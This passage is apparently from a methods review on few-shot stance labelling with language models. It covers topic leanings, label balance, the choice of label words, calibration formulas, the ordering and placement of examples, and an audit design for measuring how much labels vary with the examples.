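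The result does not necessarily conflict with the tolerance that Reif and Schwartz observed at the same three-to-one ratio. They averaged over 197 tasks and over skews in both directions, so a large effect on a few tasks, or in only one direction, would mostly disappear.

### Leanings on particular topics

Models also seem to lean towards one side on some contested topics, even without examples in the prompt. The most common error in the 2026 UKP study by Pietroń and colleagues was labelling a No argument sentence as an argument for or against the topic. When three leading models made this error, the side they chose depended on the topic. The last column of the table, taken from the corpus counts, shows how one-sided the real arguments are.

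| Topic | Most common error | Share of all errors | Against, as a share of real arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | No argument read as Against | 43.2% | 71% |
| Marijuana legalisation | No argument read as For | 33.0% | 52% |
| Abortion | No argument read as Against | 32.3% | 55% |
| Gun control | No argument read as Against | 32.3% | 46% |
| Cloning | No argument read as Against | 31.2% | 54% |
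| Minimum wage | No argument read as For | 30.3% | 49% |
| School uniforms | No argument read as Against | 29.4% | 57% |
| Nuclear energy | No argument read as Against | 28.8% | 58% |

One of the marijuana sentences said that cocaine has a medical use but cartels control its production. The model gpt-oss-120b labelled it For, although the sentence is about a different drug and contains no argument for legalising marijuana.

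Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models learned from their training data to associate topics with a usual side. The corpus itself could also explain part of the pattern. When gpt-oss-120b mistook a No argument sentence on the death penalty for an argument, it chose Against 66.7% of the time. But 71% of the real arguments on that topic are also Against, and neutral sentences from a mostly critical debate may sound critical too.

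The model's errors on real arguments are better evidence of a leaning. On the death penalty, sentences that people had labelled For made up 37.7% of its errors, and sentences labelled Against made up 21.2%. The corpus has fewer than half as many For sentences as Against sentences on this topic, so a For sentence was about four times as likely to get a wrong label. This could be because the model leans towards Against or because arguments for the death penalty are harder to recognise.

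In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found similar differences between targets with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. For each target, they calculated the share of texts with each stance that the model labeled correctly, then measured how much these shares varied between stances. A higher number means a stronger bias toward some labels. On the SemEval-2016 tweets, adding four examples with written reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's average from 22.6 to 13.5 but raised Llama 2's from 17.6 to 27.6. Telling the models to ignore their attitude to the target changed these averages by only about a point.

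These leanings and the judge experiment suggest that skewing the examples towards the side a model already favours may move its labels more than an equal skew the other way, though nobody has tested this on stance data. If so, extra Against examples on the death penalty would have a large effect and extra For examples a small one, with the reverse on marijuana.

A test could use six examples per prompt, always with two labelled No argument. The other four would be three For and one Against, two of each, or one For and three Against. Each mix would need perhaps ten different example sets, so that one odd sentence could not decide the result, and every label should come last equally often. The test would compare the share of test sentences that receive each label, on both topics. If For examples shifted the labels more than Against examples did on both topics, the cause would be something about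 the label or the sentences rather than the topic leaning.

### Equal counts or the corpus mix

A researcher with room for ten nuclear energy examples could use about three per label, or match the label proportions in the corpus with two For, two Against and six No argument. Matching the corpus shows the model that most sentences contain no argument, while equal counts give it more examples of For and Against, the labels that matter most for describing the debate.

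Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (2025), compared using the same number of examples for each label with drawing examples at random, which on average reproduces the corpus's label mix. They tested three models on four datasets, none about stance, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Only one dataset was clearly imbalanced, a set of tweets labelled with one of four emotions. The rarest, optimism, accounted for 9% of the tweets. The table shows F1 for that label.

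| Model | Random draws | Equal counts, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 |

Equal counts helped the two smaller models recognise optimism but made little difference to Llama 3.3. Across all the datasets, Llama 3.3 also had the smallest overall gain from balancing. Newer and larger models may gain even less.

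The random draws often contained no optimistic tweet at all. If optimistic tweets were as common in the pool as in the test data, a prompt with four random examples would lack one about 70% of the time, and a prompt with 12 about a third of the time. Part of the gain may therefore come from having at least one example of each label. A set that follows the corpus mix can also guarantee that, but the study did not include one. The same problem arises with stance labels. Six random death penalty sentences from the UKP corpus would include none labeled For about 45% of the time.

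Copying the corpus mix can also distort measurements of opinion. If seven of ten examples that take a side are Against because an old corpus had that ratio, the prompt may push new labels towards the same ratio. If support for the policy has since grown, the labels may show only part of the increase.

It seems safest to use equal numbers of For and Against examples and to use the development set to choose the number of No argument examples. Extra No argument examples might stop a model from reading arguments into neutral sentences, but no study has tested this. Another option is to state in the prompt that most sentences contain no argument. In the survey task described earlier, adding a similar note to the label descriptions raised Gemini's accuracy by eight points but did not help GPT-4o.

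### The choice of label words

Using the same number of examples for each label does not correct a model's preference for particular label words. Stance datasets use many label pairs, such as "pro" and "con", "agree" and "disagree", or "support" and "deny". Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested many such sets on nine stance datasets, changing only the label words in the prompt. The table shows macro-F1 with the worst words, the dataset's own words and the best words.

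| Dataset and its own label words | Llama 3.1 8B | Flan-T5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| IBMCS (pro, con) | 0.300 / 0.759 / 0.898 | 0.807 / 0.939 / 0.960 |
| Perspectrum (support, undermine) | 0.376 / 0.809 / 0.909 | 0.836 / 0.939 / 0.940 |
| SemEval-2016 (favour, against, neither) | 0.456 / 0.676 / 0.735 | 0.166 / 0.467 / 0.706 |
| VAST (pro, con, neutral) | 0.175 / 0.237 / 0.409 | 0.155 / 0.311 / 0.496 |

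Some label words made a model choose one label almost every time. When the options were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" for every SemEval tweet. Llama 3 chose "con" far too often on a set of news claims when the options were "pro", "con" and "neutral".

The best scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers found the best words by trying many sets on the same sentences. The drop from the original words to the worst ones is still too large to ignore. "For" and "against" are reasonable words for some models but not all. On a dataset that uses them, Llama 3.1 scored 0.749 with those words, close to its best of 0.769, while Flan-T5 scored 0.631, well below its best of 0.776.

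Longer labels such as "agree with the claim" made little difference on average. The order of the options in the instructions also mattered little on average, but changing it could still lower the score of a good set of words by more than 0.2.

The study also offers a method, LOADS, for choosing words without human labels. It runs 100 unlabelled texts through the model with each candidate set of words, measures how unevenly the units in the model's last feed-forward layer respond, and picks the set with the fewest extreme responses. Prompts with fewer extreme responses tended to score higher, although this relationship was weak or absent for some datasets. LOADS requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services. A researcher with a development set can instead score three or four sets of words on it.

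All these prompts were zero-shot. Examples might reduce the effect of the label words by showing how the labels apply, but the study did not test this. Anyone who changes the label words also has to change them in the examples.

### Calibration with an empty input

A researcher can also leave the prompt alone and correct the model's answers afterwards. Zhao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's bias toward certain labels usually shifted all its probabilities in the same direction. With one film-review prompt, the model gave too many sentences a high probability of being positive. Raising the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 68% would have made its labels 94% accurate.

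Finding the best cut-off requires labelled data, so they estimated the shift by replacing the sentence to be labelled with an input that had no content, such as "N/A", and recording the label probabilities. In one prompt with a negative and a positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, where a model without a preference would give 50%. For the estimate itself, they averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word.

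Contextual calibration, as they called the method, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability of label $j$ for sentence $x$, and $p_j^{\text{cf}}$ is its probability for the content-free input, the corrected label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \frac{p_j(x)}{p_j^{\text{cf}}}$$

In matrix form, this multiplies the probabilities by $W = \operatorname{diag}(p^{\text{cf}})^{-1}$. Suppose the model assigns For, Against and No argument probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the empty input, and 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for a sentence.

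| | For | Against | No argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sentence | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Sentence divided by empty input | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

The answer changes from For to Against. The model gave For the highest probability, but that probability was lower than when there was no sentence.

This calculation assumes that an empty input should receive equal probabilities. That is reasonable for positive and negative film reviews, but "N/A" contains no argument, so a good stance model should label it No argument. Suppose a model does so, with probabilities of 0.03 for For, 0.02 for Against and 0.95 for No argument. If it gives a neutral sentence probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, dividing them by the "N/A" values produces 3.33, 2.50 and 0.89. This changes the sentence's label from No argument to For, even though the original label was correct.

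One possible fix is to correct only the balance between For and Against and leave the probability of No argument unchanged. In the first case above, For and Against have a combined probability of 0.85. Dividing that in the ratio 0.90 to 1.33 gives For 0.34 and Against 0.51, so the answer is still Against. This variant is untested, and it can't correct a bias toward or away from the No argument label.

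Empty inputs have caused similar trouble elsewhere. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model tended to predict a match because the two texts were identical. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration brought little or no improvement in their tests and made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models, which include most models that stance researchers use now.

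### Calibration with real sentences

Batch calibration, the alternative that Zhou and colleagues propose, estimates the preference from the test sentences themselves. It averages each label's probability over a batch of $M$ unlabelled sentences and subtracts the logarithm of that average:

$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_j(x_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_j \left[\log p_j(x) - \gamma \log \bar{p}_j\right]$$

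The basic method sets the strength $\gamma$ to 1, which is the same as dividing by the average. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing changes. A researcher with labelled sentences can try several values and keep the best.

Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 language tasks, none of them stance classification, using Google's PaLM 2 models and one example per label. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. Contextual calibration lowered the small model's average to 62.4% and raised the large one's to 77.8%. Batch calibration worked well with about ten unlabelled sentences, and tuning its strength on labelled data added about one point on the small model.

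The basic method pushes the labels towards equal shares, which is a danger on contested topics. In the UKP sentences on nuclear energy, 17% are For, 24% Against and 59% No argument. Suppose a model has no unwanted preference and its average probabilities match these shares exactly. If it gives a sentence probabilities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, the label should stay No argument. Dividing by the averages gives 1.47, 0.42 and 1.10, so the label changes to For. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the scores would be 0.61, 0.20 and 0.85, and the label would stay No argument.

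If the true shares $\pi_j$ are known, the correction can aim for them by choosing the label with the highest $\pi_j\,p_j(x)/\bar{p}_j$. In the nuclear case, the shares equal the averages, so they cancel out and the labels correctly stay the same. The shares can be estimated from a random sample of labelled sentences. The sample should come from the debate under study, because shares from an older corpus would bias the new labels toward the old balance of opinion.

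Reif and Schwartz use the examples in the prompt to estimate the preference. They remove one example, ask the model to label its sentence using the rest, and repeat this for every example. They then average the probabilities among examples with the same label before averaging across labels:

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{i:\,y_i=\ell} p_j(x_i \mid \text{prompt without example } i)$$

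Here $L$ is the number of labels and $n_\ell$ the number of examples with label $\ell$. Because each label counts equally, six "No argument" examples do not outweigh two "For" examples. The estimate then replaces the empty input in the division. With 8 or 16 examples, this method clearly outperformed contextual calibration and a variant that uses random words, including in instruction-tuned models. It works poorly for a prompt with one example per label, since removing an example leaves its label with none. A researcher with a development set can apply the same two-stage average to its sentences.

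The correction should be separate for each target, since a model may lean towards Against on the death penalty and towards For on marijuana. These opposite leanings could cancel out in an average over both topics. Li and colleagues train a small second model to correct each stance label individually, using the text and the first model's explanation. This can capture differences between sentences, but it requires a labelled training set.

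All these methods except the trained corrector require the probability of every label, which some commercial services do not provide. Running the same prompt 20 times and counting the labels gives only a rough substitute, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. Models that reason before answering pose another problem. Their reasoning has usually settled the label before they write it, so its probability is close to 1.

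Even with full access, labels of different lengths are hard to compare. "No argument" usually takes more tokens than "For", and multiplying more probabilities together tends to give a smaller number. Reif and Schwartz average the log-probability per token to allow for this. Single-letter labels avoid the problem, but on UKP, prompts that asked for letters did worse on average than prompts that asked for words.

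## Ordering the examples

The three examples in the nuclear energy prompt can stand in six orders. Six examples, two per label, can stand in 720, but many of these orders show the labels in the same sequence. The number of different label sequences is

$$\frac{6!}{2!\,2!\,2!} = 90$$

Each sequence of labels covers eight orders of the examples, because the two examples with the same label can swap places. Ordering a prompt therefore means choosing both where each label goes and which sentence fills each place. "For", "Against" and "No argument" each come last in 30 of the 90 sequences.

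### Why order can matter

Most current language models process text from left to right. They compute a vector for each token from that token and the ones before it, never from the ones after it. For the token $t_i$ in position $i$,

$$h_i = f(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_i)$$

In the nuclear prompt, the sentence about a reactor powering a city comes before the one about spent fuel. The reactor sentence therefore affects the vectors for the spent-fuel sentence, but not the other way around. Swapping the two examples changes both sets of vectors, and the label depends on all of them.

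*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) compared left-to-right models with prefix models, in which every token in the prompt can attend to every other. On film reviews and exam questions, the left-to-right models were more sensitive to the order of the examples.

Early examples can also have a lasting effect. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of numbers instead of text. They showed a model examples of a linear function, switched to a quadratic one, and measured its errors on the quadratic. The errors were larger when the model had seen more linear examples. Additional quadratic examples reduced the errors, but each one helped less than the last. These toy models illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence of how strong it is in a commercial model.

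Models differ in which end of the prompt influences them more. In a test on film reviews, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) perturbed either the first 28 or the last 28 examples in a prompt. Llama 2 7B did worse when the perturbed examples came last (58.1% accuracy, against 70.1% when they came first). Llama 3.1 8B did worse when they came first (85.2% against 92.8%), and so did Qwen2.5 3B (93.6% against 98.9%). The paper associates sensitivity to the last examples with small models, but the Qwen model, the smallest of the three, was more sensitive to the first examples. A model's age may matter more than its size.

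### Good and bad orders in early models

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four example film reviews, two positive and two negative, with versions of two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing.

An order that worked well with one model could work badly with another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Across the 24 orders, the scores of the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Label sequences were just as inconsistent across models, so the researchers could not recommend a pattern such as alternating positive and negative.

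Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Contextual calibration, which corrects for this bias, raised accuracy considerably but left large differences between orders.

### Choosing an order by entropy

Lu and colleagues wanted to find good orders without labelling more data. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a prompt for every possible order of the examples.
2. Give each prompt to the model without a sentence to classify, and let the model continue the pattern by writing a new sentence and label.
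3. Collect the new sentences and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
4. Classify all these sentences with every prompt.
5. Score each prompt by how evenly it spreads the labels, and keep the four highest-scoring orders.

The score in the last step is the entropy of the labels. If a prompt gives label $v$ to a share $p_v$ of the sentences, then

$$\text{GlobalE} = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

With three labels, the maximum score is 1.10, reached when the model gives each label equally often. A prompt scores 0.39 if the model answers "No argument" 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two labels. A second measure, LocalE, is the average entropy of the model's label probabilities for each sentence, so prompts that make the model overconfident score lower.

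Across 11 classification tasks, Lu and colleagues measured an average relative improvement of 13% with GlobalE and 9.6% with LocalE. A relative gain of 13% would raise a score of 60% to about 68%. The benefit was smallest where order hardly mattered. On film reviews, for example, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with or without GlobalE.

Like basic batch calibration, GlobalE favours equal label shares, which are not always the right goal on contested topics. The label mix of the UKP sentences on nuclear energy, for example, has an entropy of 0.96. If the sentences in the fourth step had this mix, GlobalE would rank a prompt that wrongly split them into equal thirds above one that labelled them all correctly. But the model generates these sentences, so they might be roughly balanced if the examples are. Before using this method on stance, it is worth reading a sample of them to check.

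### Order compared with selection

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of changing the examples and changing their order on the same scale, which can help a researcher with limited time decide whether to test more example sets or more orders. They drew ten example sets per dataset, put each into ten orders, and tested every combination on 500 texts or questions. They used 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Classification prompts had two examples per label, or 8 to 28 in all.

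To apply the same order to different sets, they first sorted each set by label and then alphabetically. An order is then a fixed rearrangement of that list, so it produces the same label sequence with every set. With $M$ sets and $P$ orders, let $r_i$ be the standard deviation of set $i$'s accuracy across the orders, and $c_j$ the standard deviation of accuracy across the sets when all of them are in order $j$. The two measures are the averages

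$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}{M}$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_P}{P}$$

An invented grid of accuracies with three sets and three orders shows the calculation:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 2 |
| Set B | 73 | 72 | 71 | 1 |
| Set C | 76 | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 0 | 3 | |

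Order sensitivity is the average of the last column, 2.3 points. Selection sensitivity is the average of the bottom row, 2 points.

In the real experiment, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity averaged 2.25, only about 14% more. The next table shows both for each dataset.

| Dataset | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| New York Times topics | 2.29 | 2.23 |
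| New York Times locations | 1.89 | 2.16 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 1.68 | 2.23 |

The two kinds of sensitivity differed least on news topics and most on school maths. Stance labelling is a classification task, so the news results are probably more relevant to it.

For GPT-5-nano, the order of the examples mattered more than their selection (2.34 points against 1.98), the reverse of the usual ranking. The difference came mainly from AG News, DBpedia and MATH. On the other four datasets, the two figures were within 0.2 points of each other. Order also mattered slightly more than selection for one of the DeepSeek models (2.87 against 2.81).

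The averages for order and selection can be similar because of how the two interact, even if their separate effects differ in size. In the invented grid, every set averages 72, and the three orders average 73, 72 and 71, so neither the set nor the order matters much by itself. The results depend mainly on the combination: set C is best in order 1 and worst in order 3. This variation counts towards both measures, which makes them more similar. It may explain much of the similarity in the real results, because sorting alphabetically puts unrelated sentences in the same position. If so, choosing the best set in one order and then the best order for that set could miss a better combination.

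### Why the newer figures are smaller

The average of two points is much smaller than the 35-point gap in the early models partly because the two figures measure different things. A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, whereas the 35 points separate the best order from the worst. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 24 are about 3.9 apart. A standard deviation of 1.97 points therefore implies a gap of roughly 6 points among ten orders and 8 among 24.

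The models and prompts account for most of the remaining difference. Lu and colleagues used four examples, and the two largest versions of GPT-2 had standard deviations above 10 points on film reviews. Li and colleagues used newer models and at least eight examples.

In newer models, order often matters less when the prompt has more examples. *Seeing the Unseen* tested Mistral 7B on detecting illicit advertising and found that the standard deviation of F1 across orderings was 3.1 points with four examples, 4.8 with eight, 1.5 with 16 and 0.6 with 64. With 13 categories instead of two, it stayed between about 1.3 and 1.8 points regardless of the number of examples. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that adding examples did not reliably reduce the effect of order in GPT-2.

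When examples include worked reasoning, their order can matter more as the number of examples grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples. On ordinary classification, results varied little between orders when there were many examples, but on reasoning tasks the variation grew as the prompt got longer. A stance prompt whose examples explain their labels may therefore need more testing than one that shows only the labels.

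The choice of example sentences can also make a small prompt less sensitive to their order. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) tested all six orders of three examples on medical text. On two of its datasets, results varied least with example sets that its method had chosen partly for diversity. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the mean loss in text classification, and treats order as a minor factor there. This figure can't be converted into points of accuracy because loss depends on the model's probabilities.

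The order of examples can still have a large effect. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had an order sensitivity of 8.8 points on DBpedia. Its accuracy averaged 32.6% across 128 orders but reached 64.3% with the best one.

### Searching for a good order

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose trying random orders on a development set and keeping the best. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to recover over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set. Using more than about 250 development texts brought little further benefit.

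An average order may already be close to the best one, so "over 98%" is less impressive than it sounds. The table shows accuracy in percent for three models of similar size, with 128 orders and 1,000 development texts.

| Model and dataset | Average order | Chosen order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, New York Times topics | 63.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, New York Times topics | 63.2 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
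| Qwen2.5 7B, New York Times topics | 62.5 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 7B, DBpedia | 84.7 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DBpedia | 32.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DBpedia | 77.4 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The search greatly improved Llama's poor score on DBpedia and usually added two to four points elsewhere. For Gemma on DBpedia, the chosen order scored slightly below the average order, though it still reached 97% of the best order's score.

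A search can also select an order that scored well by chance. Suppose that on 10% of sentences, one of two orders gives the right label and the other doesn't. With 250 development sentences, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 2 points, about as large as the typical spread between orders. The selected order's development score will therefore tend to be too high, and measuring its real accuracy requires fresh test sentences.

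Good orders did not transfer between the two maths datasets. When Li and colleagues used the best order for each dataset on the other, it did about as well as a random order. This is unsurprising, since the same position in an alphabetical list holds an unrelated problem in each dataset. A label sequence such as For, Against, No argument means the same in a prompt about abortion as in one about guns, so it might transfer better, but Li and colleagues could not test that with the maths datasets.

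With long prompts, random search covers only a tiny fraction of the orders. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use the results of earlier trials to decide which orders to try next. Their method gives each example $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and fills the prompt from the front, choosing each example with a probability that depends on its score. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which gives an order $\pi$ the probability

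$$P(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{s=r}^{n} e^{\theta_{\pi_s}}}$$

Suppose that $e^{\theta}$ is 2 for the example labeled "For" and 1 for the examples labeled "Against" and "No argument". The order "For", "Against", "No argument" then has a probability of 2/4 × 1/2 × 1, or 25%, compared with one in six, or about 17%, if all the scores were equal.

The search starts with equal scores. In each of 15 rounds, it samples 15 orders, tests them on labelled data, keeps the best fifth and adjusts the scores to make similar orders more likely. Finally, it draws ten orders and picks the one that does best on held-out data. A single set of scores cannot represent a rule such as "B works well only straight after A", so one version combines four sets. The table compares that version with the original order and with a random search that tried the same number of orders. It shows average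 accuracy in percent across five tasks, including sentiment and news topics.

| Examples | Qwen2.5 7B: original / random search / Plackett–Luce | Llama 3.1 8B: original / random search / Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.2 / 73.6 / 74.1 | 70.7 / 73.3 / 73.5 |
| 8 | 72.6 / 74.8 / 76.1 | 73.1 / 75.9 / 76.9 |
| 16 | 73.4 / 74.7 / 76.5 | 73.5 / 77.0 / 78.7 |
| 32 | 74.3 / 76.0 / 76.8 | 76.3 / 78.0 / 79.9 |

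Random search provided more than half of the total gain in most cases. Four examples can be ordered in only 24 ways, so both searches could try nearly all of them, and the remaining difference is probably due to chance. The gains depended heavily on the task. With 16 examples, the Plackett–Luce search raised Llama's accuracy from 84.1% to 93.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, but only from 92.1% to 92.8% on film reviews.

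Batorski and Swoboda also tested the two entropy measures. With four examples, GlobalE lowered Qwen's average by 0.1 points and raised Llama's by 1.0, while LocalE raised Qwen's by 1.0 and Llama's by 1.6. Newer models may have less to gain, but the comparison may also be unfair to the original method, because Batorski and Swoboda describe the measures as favouring confident predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues kept the orders with the highest entropy.

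A stance prompt with three examples has only six possible orders, so a researcher can test them all without a search algorithm. Doing so on 250 development sentences takes 1,500 short queries. If the labels change considerably between orders, the researcher can label each test sentence with all six and take the most common answer. *Seeing the Unseen* similarly suggests averaging over several orders when a prompt has very few examples. Voting takes six times as many queries, but every label comes last equally often, which offsets a model's bias toward the last label shown.

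### Moving the whole block of examples

The whole block of examples can also move within the prompt while the examples keep their order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested four positions with five examples and ten open models. They placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a user's message, or before or after the question in the user's message.

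On MMLU, average accuracy was 68.9%, 69.5% and 68.7% with the examples in the three positions before the question, but only 45.2% with them after it. Accuracy without examples was 33.6%, which is low for questions with four options, so the examples may have helped partly by showing the answer format.

Moving the block of examples within the prompt changed up to 45.5% of a small Qwen model's labels on AG News. Larger models were generally more stable, and no position was best for every model and task. Llama 3 70B tended to do best with the examples directly before the question.

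These results make it more plausible that example placement contributed to the poor few-shot scores on the UKP corpus, since the template that Pietroń and colleagues used in 2025 also put the examples after the sentence to be labelled. The template may not account for all of Llama 8B's losses, because exam questions are a different task and, in the MMLU test, even prompts with badly placed examples scored higher on average than prompts with none. Still, placing the examples before the sentence is safer and takes no extra effort.

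### The missing test on stance labels

No published study appears to have reordered the examples in a stance prompt and measured how the For and Against labels changed. The main order experiments use film reviews, news topics, encyclopedia entries and school-style questions. Pietroń and colleagues always used the same label sequence, and Ajjour and Wachsmuth always sorted their examples by topic. *Improving In-Context Learning with Prediction Feedback for Sentiment Analysis* (2024) includes a dataset of political tweets labeled "favor" and "against", but its order results are for restaurant reviews and emotions in tweets. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, treated order as beyond its scope.

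The closest evidence comes from a study of offensive language in political tweets. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) gave six models 20 examples, half of them offensive. They put all the inoffensive examples first in one version and shuffled all 20 in the other. The test tweets were about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and COVID-19.

With one example set, shuffling the grouped examples lowered Llama 3 8B's macro-F1 from 0.690 to 0.546, slightly below its score without examples. The F1 scores imply that the model called about 53% of the tweets offensive with the grouped examples and 76% with the shuffled ones, compared with 33% for the human labellers. A preference for the last label cannot explain the increase, because it was the grouped prompt that ended with ten offensive examples.

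With another set of examples, which human labellers had found harder to agree on, shuffling slightly raised the scores of all six models. The effect of the order therefore depended on the examples used. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco suggest that the best order depends on model size, but they tried only one shuffled order in each comparison, which is weak evidence for such a pattern. They also tested tweets about Brexit, but only 18 of those were hateful, too few to reveal a modest effect.

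A direct test on stance could use the UKP sentences on abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. For each topic, a researcher would draw ten sets with one checked example per label and put each set in all six orders, keeping the target and definitions the same. With 60 prompts and 500 test sentences per topic, the test would take 90,000 short queries per model, plus some repeats of identical queries to measure how much the labels vary by chance.

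Applying the formulas from *Order Matters* to the resulting grids would give order and selection sensitivity for each topic. The results should also include the share of sentences given each label. If the model labeled more gun control sentences Against whenever an Against example came last, whichever example it was, the cause would be the order of the labels. If the direction of the change varied from one set of examples to another, the cause would be the particular example sentences and how they combine.

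A second round could use six examples, two per label, to separate these causes more clearly. It would compare several of the 90 possible label sequences and test each with more than one arrangement of the sentences, swapping only sentences that share a label. These swaps keep the label sequence the same, so any change in the model's output would come from the sentences alone.

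## Measuring how far the labels depend on the examples

A researcher can measure how much the labels depend on the examples by labelling one fixed set of test sentences with many prompts, each containing a different set of examples. Checking, balancing and ordering the examples carefully does not show how different the labels would have been with other examples. The test is small enough to run before labelling a whole corpus.

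### An audit of one topic

1. Fix the target, the label definitions and the rule for invalid replies.
2. Draw 200 sentences at random from the texts under study, and have two people label them independently and settle their disagreements.
3. From other sentences, build 60 prompts as in the order test proposed above: ten checked example sets, each in all six orders.
4. Label all 200 sentences with every prompt.
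5. Pick one prompt and run it ten more times without changing anything.

Step 4 takes 60 × 200 = 12,000 calls per topic, and step 5 adds 2,000. If a call uses about 250 tokens, the total is 3.5 million tokens, or $3.50 at a price of one dollar per million. A model that reasons before answering will cost several times more. Hand labeling is the main expense. At half a minute per sentence, each reader needs an hour and 40 minutes to label the test sentences, plus time to check 30 examples.

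In step 3, the researcher should draw examples by the same rule planned for the real prompt, such as a random choice within each label. A system that retrieves new examples for every sentence has no fixed set to vary, so the researcher can instead run it ten times, each time with a random half of the example pool.

Testing fewer than ten sets of examples can easily mislead. Ahmad and colleagues, whose judge experiment was described earlier, also drew five different single examples for their system that answers questions about videos. Its accuracy on one dataset ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, depending on the draw. The best draw beat the prompt without examples by 16.1 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Ten draws with the same average and spread would have made the gain significant. Accuracy varied much less when prompts had four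 examples, apart from the one set with mostly Yes labels.

Only accuracy and similar scores need the hand labels. A researcher can measure how often labels flip and how the share of For labels changes on as many unlabelled sentences as the budget allows.

### Separating selection, order and chance

The simplest analysis compares prompts two at a time. The 60 prompts make 1,770 pairs, which fall into three groups. The 11 runs of the repeated prompt add a fourth group. The flip rates in the table are invented.

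| What differs between the two | Pairs | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 55 | 3% |
| Order only | 150 | 8% |
| Example set only | 270 | 13% |
| Example set and order | 1,350 | 15% |

Here, changing the order flips 5 points more labels than chance does, and changing the example set flips 10 points more.

Flip rates do not show whether the flips cancel out. For that, let $y_{so}$ be the share of sentences labelled For with set $s$ in order $o$, and split it into parts:

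$$y_{so} = m + a_s + b_o + c_{so} + e_{so}$$

The overall average is $m$, the effect of the set is $a_s$, the effect of the label order is $b_o$, the extra effect of that set in that order is $c_{so}$, and chance variation between runs is $e_{so}$. *Order Matters* includes $c_{so}$ in its sensitivity measures for both selection and order, while this split keeps it separate.

Suppose the ten set averages have a variance of 16.3 (in squared percentage points) and the six order averages have a variance of 4. Suppose also that the grid has a variance of 12 after both kinds of average are subtracted, and that the repeated runs have a variance of 2.

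| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example set | 16.3 − 2/6 | 16.0 | 4.0 points |
| Order | 4 − 12/10 | 2.8 | 1.7 points |
| Set and order combined | 12 − 2 | 10.0 | 3.2 points |
| Chance between runs | from the repeats | 2.0 | 1.4 points |

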